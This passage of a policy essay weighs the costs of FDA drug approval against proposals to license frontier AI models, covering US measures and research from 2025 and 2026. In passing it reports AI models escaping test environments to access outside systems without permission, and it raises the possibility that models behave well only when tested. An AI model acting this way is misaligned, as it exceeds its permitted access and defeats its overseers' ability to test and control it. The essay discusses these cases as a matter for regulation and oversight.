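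If his account is right, the decision was appalling. But it concerned safety, which Tabarrok would leave to the FDA, so an agency without the efficacy rule could have made the same mistake.

Off-label prescribing is the example that best fits Tabarrok's proposed reform, which he describes as an expansion of the practice. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, but doctors may prescribe it for others, and perhaps 20 per cent of American prescriptions are for such uses. Doctors gave ketamine for depression, for instance, before the FDA had approved it as a psychiatric drug. Alexander worried that doctors would stick to old, familiar drugs without FDA approval to protect them in court. Tabarrok replied that they already prescribe off-label without much fear of lawsuits.

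Off-label prescribing shows that doctors can find a second use for a drug after the FDA has approved it for a first. By then the drug has been through large trials and usually years of ordinary use, so doctors know the dose and the common side effects. They would have much less evidence for judging a new drug with a red label.

### The argument with Telford

Telford and Tabarrok first disagreed about what companies would sell. Telford said that 90 per cent of the drugs entering clinical trials are less safe or effective than existing treatments, so releasing them all would do more harm than good. Tabarrok answered that a company would ruin its brand by selling bad drugs, which is why carmakers don't sell their failed designs. Telford replied that engineers can test a car before anyone buys it, but the only way to find out what a drug does is to give it to people.

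So Tabarrok chose surgery as a closer comparison, since patients are unconscious during the operation and good trials are rare. Tabarrok (2024), in *Surgery Works Well Without The FDA*, pointed out that surgeons need no federal approval for a new operation and that surgery keeps improving anyway. In Scotland, for example, the share of emergency surgery patients who died in hospital fell by more than two-thirds between 1997 and 2016.

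Commenters on *Surgery Works Well Without The FDA* found several problems with this comparison. The FDA approves the devices that surgeons use, from scalpels to replacement joints. Surgeons also tend to learn quickly whether an operation has gone wrong, while a drug's harms can take years to appear. And a falling death rate shows that operations have become safer, not that they help patients. The Hoover Institution describes a trial of a knee operation that American surgeons perform 700,000 times a year, in which patients given a sham operation did as well as or better than those given the real one. Without an efficacy rule, a market might let ineffective treatments become this common. Tabarrok conceded that Telford's data and arguments had lowered his confidence in the comparison.

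Telford next objected that before the FDA existed, Americans bought patent medicines that were useless and sometimes poisonous. Tabarrok replied that the main problem in the nineteenth century was a lack of real treatments, so even a strict regulator in the 1870s would have had little worth approving. He is probably right that new inventions did far more for medicine than screening did. But companies now sell real treatments alongside useless ones, and patients must tell them apart. In 2017 the FDA listed 22 products that had looked promising in early trials but disappointed in later ones, 14 of them because they didn't work, according to the University of Sydney's *Don't relax drug approval process, experts warn* (2017). The FDA picked these cases to make a point, so they don't show how common such failures are, but they do show that promising early results can mislead even people who know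 the science well.

Telford also invoked Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence before learning why someone put it up. Disasters led to many of the FDA's powers, and Telford thought the rules held lessons that a reformer could easily miss. Tabarrok answered that if scandals shaped the agency, it will have learned mostly to avoid scandal, and the absence of a drug rarely causes one. This is his best reply to Telford. It explains why the rules would err towards caution, but not by how much.

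Telford also argued that approval produces reliable evidence, because a company that must prove its drug works has a reason to do good science, and later researchers can learn from the results. Tabarrok agreed that the evidence is valuable but thought the FDA was getting it in the wrong way, by making all drug development more expensive. He compared this to forcing every carbon-removal company through years of costly tests before it could switch on a machine. He would rather double the budget of the National Institutes of Health, have the government run trials, and reward drugs that later prove effective.

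That might produce more evidence than the present system if Congress paid for it, but repealing the efficacy rule would not make Congress pay. Patients may also be hard to recruit for a trial that gives half of them a placebo when all of them could buy the drug. A drug developer who commented on the surgery essay said most scientists in the field respect the FDA for keeping them honest. The developer recalled that Zantac overtook Tagamet, the first drug of its kind for stomach ulcers, through aggressive marketing despite minimal clinical benefit.

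### Would dropping efficacy trials save much?

A commenter on Tabarrok's reply to Telford doubted that the reform would cut costs much, because proving a drug safe may take a larger trial than proving it effective. The commenter would not bother with a drug that cured fewer than 5 per cent of patients, but would avoid one that killed even 1 per cent. If nobody recovers from the disease without treatment, a trial of 59 people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person cured by a drug that cures 5 per cent. A trial needs 299 people to have the same chance of including at least one death from a drug that kills 1 per cent.

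Few diseases are that simple, and efficacy trials are often enormous. If a drug lowers the five-year risk of a heart attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, researchers need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. In Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*, Tomas Philipson, a former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, says that most of the decade a drug takes to get through the FDA is spent establishing its effectiveness.

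The commenter still has a point, because the large trials that test whether a drug works also reveal its rarer harms. If Tabarrok's "basic" safety testing means small early trials, his reform would save a lot of money but miss many of those harms. If it means trials with thousands of patients, companies would still have to pay for most of the expensive testing.

### Is the FDA too strict or too lax?

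In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the effect of the 1962 rule. He compared what consumers saved by not buying useless drugs with what they lost because good drugs never reached the market. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he concluded that the rule cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on all prescriptions. His estimate supports Tabarrok, but it is old and depends on how many of the missing drugs would have worked.

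A newer study suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, started from the usual statistical standard, which gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. They asked which standard would do the least harm to patients. If a drug is as likely to work as not, the expected harm is

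½ c₁(αN + n) + ½ c₂N(β + γn)

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n is the number in each half of the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a good one is β. The harm to each patient from a useless drug's side effects is c₁, and the harm from going without a good drug is c₂. The last term, γn, is the harm from making everyone wait while the trial recruits more people. With the value they chose for γ, waiting for a trial with 1,000 people in each half does 4 per cent as much harm as rejecting a good drug outright.

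They scored harms from 0 to 1 using data on death and disability. Side effects scored 0.07 for every drug, while pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Missing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad for each patient as approving a useless one, and the best standard would let a useless drug through 27.9 per cent of the time. For prostate cancer the best figure is 1.2 per cent, which is stricter than the usual standard. In the final version of the study, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

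The usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version. It is too lax for the other five, which are common diseases like diabetes and breast cancer and account for about three-quarters of all the cases on the list. But the errors are much smaller for those five, as Alex Tabarrok noted when he praised the study in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015). He thought it underestimated the harm of strictness, because it treated the supply of new drugs as fixed when expensive trials discourage companies from developing them.

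A much looser approval standard would also give companies reason to test many more drugs they didn't believe in. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, a 2024 paper on how companies respond to approval standards, uses $200 million as the cost of a late-stage trial. If a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, testing it is worthwhile on average only if approval would be worth more than $8 billion. At 27.9 per cent, that threshold falls to about $720 million. The paper suggests loosening the standard for less lucrative drugs, where companies have less incentive to test useless ones.

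Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed that half the drugs on trial work, in which case about 22 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under their looser standard would be useless. If only one drug in ten worked, about 72 per cent of those approved under the same standard would be useless, and the best standard would have to be stricter. Their result also does not support scrapping efficacy trials. Even for pancreatic cancer, their ideal trial has 1,027 patients in each group, and for most of the diseases they studied, the ideal trial is larger than a conventional one.

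The FDA already relaxes its standards for the very sick, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, and some doctors think it relaxes them too much. Sensible Medicine's *Is the FDA too lax?* cites Watchman, a heart implant meant to prevent strokes. The FDA wasn't satisfied with the first trial and demanded another. The second trial missed one of its main goals, but the agency still approved the device.

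Philipson (2026), in *The FDA’s New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, gave the largest estimates of the cost of delay, writing that speeding up development by one to six years would be worth between $10 trillion and $49 trillion. He explained that Americans spent about $676 billion on medical products in 2024 and that such products are worth around 15 times their price to consumers, which gives about $10 trillion. But that is the value of a year's use of every product on the market, old and new, and a faster FDA can speed up only the new ones. The gain might reach that size over decades as new products replace old ones. The calculation also leaves out any harm from drugs that a longer trial would have shown to be useless.

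Estimates of the gains from an actual speedup are far smaller. In the 1990s Congress began letting the FDA charge drug companies fees so it could review drugs faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* puts the gain at $11 billion to $13 billion for producers and $5 billion to $19 billion for consumers. The fees shortened only the FDA's review, not the trials, so these figures can't show what Philipson's larger reform would achieve, but they are a reason to be wary of estimates in the trillions.

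In June 2026 the FDA proposed a cheaper way to prove that a drug works. Unleash Prosperity's *Hooray! FDA to Speed Up New Drugs* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidance, one good late-stage trial with confirmatory evidence will generally be enough. Unleash Prosperity, whose advocacy arm published Philipson's study, credits him with helping to bring about the change. The FDA had traditionally expected two trials. A useless drug with a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each trial would pass a single trial once in 40 attempts, but would pass two only once in 1,600, so protection against useless drugs would depend heavily on what the agency accepts as confirmation. The proposal keeps the efficacy requirement but makes it cheaper to meet, which is closer to the incremental reform Telford wanted than to the FDA of 1960.

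## Would licensing AI models repeat those costs?

Licensing would probably delay AI models, as it has delayed drugs, and it could help the largest developers keep out new ones. The harm those delays would do and the safety they would add are much harder to estimate. None of the main US measures of 2025 and 2026 formally requires a licence, although the idea came up repeatedly in 2026.

Much of what people call AI regulation is disclosure. A developer must publish its safety procedures and report accidents, but it can release any model it likes. An audit adds an independent check on whether the developer's precautions work. A licence is stricter than either because the developer can't release a model until a government body approves it.

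California's SB 53 is a disclosure law for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts all three as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, though the audits in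 Illinois will go beyond transparency.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also includes audits, but it is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four parts: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

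In early December the six signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI) added deadlines, promising to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could keep its promise and still release several models before it received a report.

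### From Hassett's remark to the Senate

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering a process for proving new AI models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The aim was to protect business and government networks from models like Anthropic's Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

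Critics immediately pointed to the FDA's delays. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that waiting for officials had held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cited the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. That second delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because American doctors could prescribe the drug off-label in the meantime.

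The AI executive order Trump signed on 2 June was nothing like drug approval. According to Tech Policy Press, he had called off the signing of an earlier draft with an hour to go, on the grounds that it might slow innovation. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the earlier draft was already voluntary for developers and that the signed order was nearly identical.

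The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the terms. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says this part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. The review framework is confidential, and in September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish it. Their request is in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

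In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute claimed in July that the voluntary system had turned into "a licensing system in disguise". When Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce and shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later, after private negotiations, with new limits on what it could do. OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

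The Fable episode looks more like a product recall than a licence, and two cases don't show that every developer now needs permission. But a company that has watched a rival lose its best product for weeks will probably treat the next request as an order. Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval, but he thinks this informal control is worse, because a formal regulator has to give technical reasons and a company can appeal. He wants Congress to write a process with clear limits. Tabarrok's reasoning about incentives supports him, because if officials can delay a model in private, the public is even less likely to learn about their errors of omission.

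Amodei proposes a real licence. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. A qualified third party would have to test any model above some threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The testers could be officials or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism.

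He had earlier preferred transparency, because rules written before the risks were clear might have produced useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough. In the same essay he worries that drug regulators will delay medicines that AI helps to discover, so he accepts much of the case against the FDA even as he asks for something like the FDA for AI.

Congress has considered similar ideas. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, leading developers would be audited twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*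 (2026). A Senate draft in September would have gone further by letting the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Days earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators were divided over how far to go. By 1 October, a Republican objection had stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

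### What would the regulator approve?

*An FDA for AI?*, by the Harvard researchers Carpenter and Ezell (2024), is the most careful test of the drug comparison. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Approval regulation works for drugs partly because the product is clearly defined, since the molecule tested in the trial is the same one pharmacies sell.

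An AI model would keep changing after a regulator approved it. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, or connect it to software that lets it do more. Either change can make it more dangerous. Requiring approval for every change would cause continual delays, but if no change needed approval, the model in use might soon be quite different from the one the regulator tested. Reactor builders suffered from a different problem, which was that the rules changed while they were building.

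Delay also uses up more of a model's useful life. If a model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of that lead, and a ten-month review, the usual length at the FDA, would outlast it. A developer would mind less if its rivals had to wait too, but the public would still get every model late.

An AI model can do harm before release, because someone may steal it or it may act on its own, whereas a drug that fails its trials harms almost nobody. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. A licence that covered only release would not have prevented any of these. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs or data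 centres, which would involve the regulator in a company's research. Amodei would apply the veto at release and rely on security standards and incident reports for the earlier stages.

### What can tests show before release?

Drug regulators mostly know what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, and a trial with thousands of patients lets them estimate how often a drug causes it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of the worst harms from AI, or even list all the harms. They compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators run on financial firms. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, because nobody had imagined one.

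Rare harms would be hard to detect even if testers knew what to look for. If a model did something disastrous once in a million tasks, testers would need to run about three million tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. That assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Carpenter and Ezell note that training might teach advanced models to behave well only when someone is testing them, in which case no number of tests would be enough.

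Some of Amodei's four dangers are easier to test for than others. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a protected network, which is the only kind of ability the June order covers. They have no comparable way to find out whether it will ever escape human control. No developer could give a regulator proof that it won't, and a regulator that accepted the absence of bad results instead might approve almost anything. Montazerhodjat and Lo could calculate the best standard for a cancer drug because they had estimates of the harm from each kind of mistake, but any such estimates for AI catastrophes would be guesses.

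### Harm to people who never chose the risk

Most of a drug's side effects fall on the person who takes it. Tabarrok's proposal to sell unproven drugs with a red warning label depends on this, since patients could read the label and decide for themselves. A label on an AI model would not protect someone infected with a virus that a terrorist had designed with the model's help. So a person could fully agree with Tabarrok about the FDA and still want AI models to be licensed.

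Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, because a reactor accident can harm people who never bought its electricity. But a reactor stays in one place and nobody can build one unnoticed, while people can copy an AI model and its developer can move to a country with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs. They are somewhat encouraged by the history of drug regulation, in which Europe started more lenient than the United States and became stricter over time.

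They also think approval has advantages over disclosure. A firm that needs a regulator's permission has a reason to test more, and to be honest if it expects to return with another product next year. Approval may also be enforceable, because frontier training takes so much computing power that data-centre owners could probably detect it, and only a few firms can afford it, at least for now.

But the checking would require staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31 per cent of their commitments to do further studies.

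Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn from lighter rules first, as drug regulators did. The 1906 drug law let officials inspect products and remove them from the market, but companies did not need approval for new drugs until the 1930s. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge the plan's weakness, which is that some AI disasters might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

### Would the biggest companies benefit?

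Testing a frontier model may cost a small developer about as much as a large one. A $20 million licence would take 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue from a company that earned $10 billion, but 40 per cent from one that earned $50 million. Tabarrok uses environmental reviews to make this argument, which is the most common form of the worry about regulatory capture.

New York's revenue threshold and Amodei's computing threshold partly address this concern because they exempt small developers. But a computing threshold spares a new company only until it trains a model large enough to compete with the leaders, which is when the leaders would most want it delayed. As training becomes more efficient, the regulator would also have to either lower the threshold and catch smaller firms or let more dangerous models through.

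Capture can also happen through the standards. Under the accord, companies write their own standards and hire their own auditors. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but companies can lobby a government agency too. Amodei runs one of the companies that could most easily pass the tests he proposes. This does not make him wrong, but his safeguards address favouritism by politicians, not the risk that a regulator could come to depend on the leading developers for its expertise. Having few firms would make a licence easier to enforce, but it would also make it easier for those firms to act together.

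Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complained in the comments under Tabarrok's essay that safety advocates had not thought much about how capture might make AI more dangerous. Another commenter, Orpheus16, replied that nearly all the policy people they talked to had considered it. Ngo didn't dispute that, but said he meant work serious enough to produce papers or at least blog posts, and he had seen little of it. He thought the strict rules favoured by the most pessimistic advocates might themselves lead to catastrophe, either through totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

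Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, was surprised, because he remembered raising regulatory capture with Ngo many times and even calling it the most likely outcome. He feared a pause that would exempt the big companies it was most needed for, and said his disillusionment about this was part of why he had left. But he thought unregulated AI was even more dangerous, and compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. Ngo distrusts this kind of reasoning. He thinks people who believe everything is doomed should avoid drastic action, because their best hope is that they are wrong, in which case it could ruin a situation that was not so bad. The surgery comparison doesn't settle this, since the two disagree about how bad the situation is.

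Kokotajlo favored only some kinds of regulation. At minimum, he proposed that developers publicly report what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could secretly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly anything a person can. They would also publish why they believe their systems have the intended goals and limits, so outsiders could see if those reasons were weak. At the other extreme, he suggested moving all AGI research into a single United Nations project.

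Companies have less to gain from capturing a reporting requirement than a licensing system, because officials can't use reporting to keep a rival off the market. The state laws partly do what Kokotajlo wanted. The federal review of frontier models does the opposite, because it lets the government but not the public learn what a model can do.

### The price of a year's delay

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, was more worried about the people who would die while waiting for AI. Before the pandemic, about 0.7 per cent of the world's population died each year. If AI would prevent all deaths, he calculated, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 0.7 per cent of people now alive, or 56 million out of 8 billion. He concluded that the pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

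AI might prevent far fewer deaths than that. If it would prevent a share *f* of all deaths, a delay of *t* years has to reduce the risk by more than

0.7 × *f* × *t* percentage points

If AI would prevent only a quarter of deaths, a one-year pause would lead to 14 million more deaths, and the threshold would fall to 0.175 points. The threshold is also lower for pessimists, because some of the people who die during a pause would have died in the catastrophe anyway. With *f* back at 1, it is about 0.63 points for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and 0.14 for someone who puts it at 80 per cent.

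Kokotajlo accepted that, for people who care mainly about those alive today, a pause would have to improve the chances of a good outcome by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. He thought a one-year pause would easily do so if it came around the time developers reached AGI. His rough guess was that it would improve those chances by at least ten points and bring about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10 per cent, so he found it hard to believe that any policy could reduce it by that much. He thought a pause might plausibly exceed 0.7 points, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer, and he was not convinced that its benefits would outweigh its harms.

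The calculation leaves out future generations, which would lower the threshold if counted, and the illness and poverty that AI might relieve, which would raise it. It also leaves out the possibility that a pause would increase the risk by giving the lead to a more reckless developer or government.

A licence need not take a year. By the same arithmetic, a 30-day review would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.06 points, or 0.014 if AI would prevent a quarter of deaths. Reviews of successive models would not add up to a much longer delay if developers could train the next model while they waited. If each model had to pass before work on the next could start, twelve reviews would add about a year. But even a 30-day review would fail Barnett's test if it could not detect the dangers that matter, because the delay would lead to deaths without reducing the risk.
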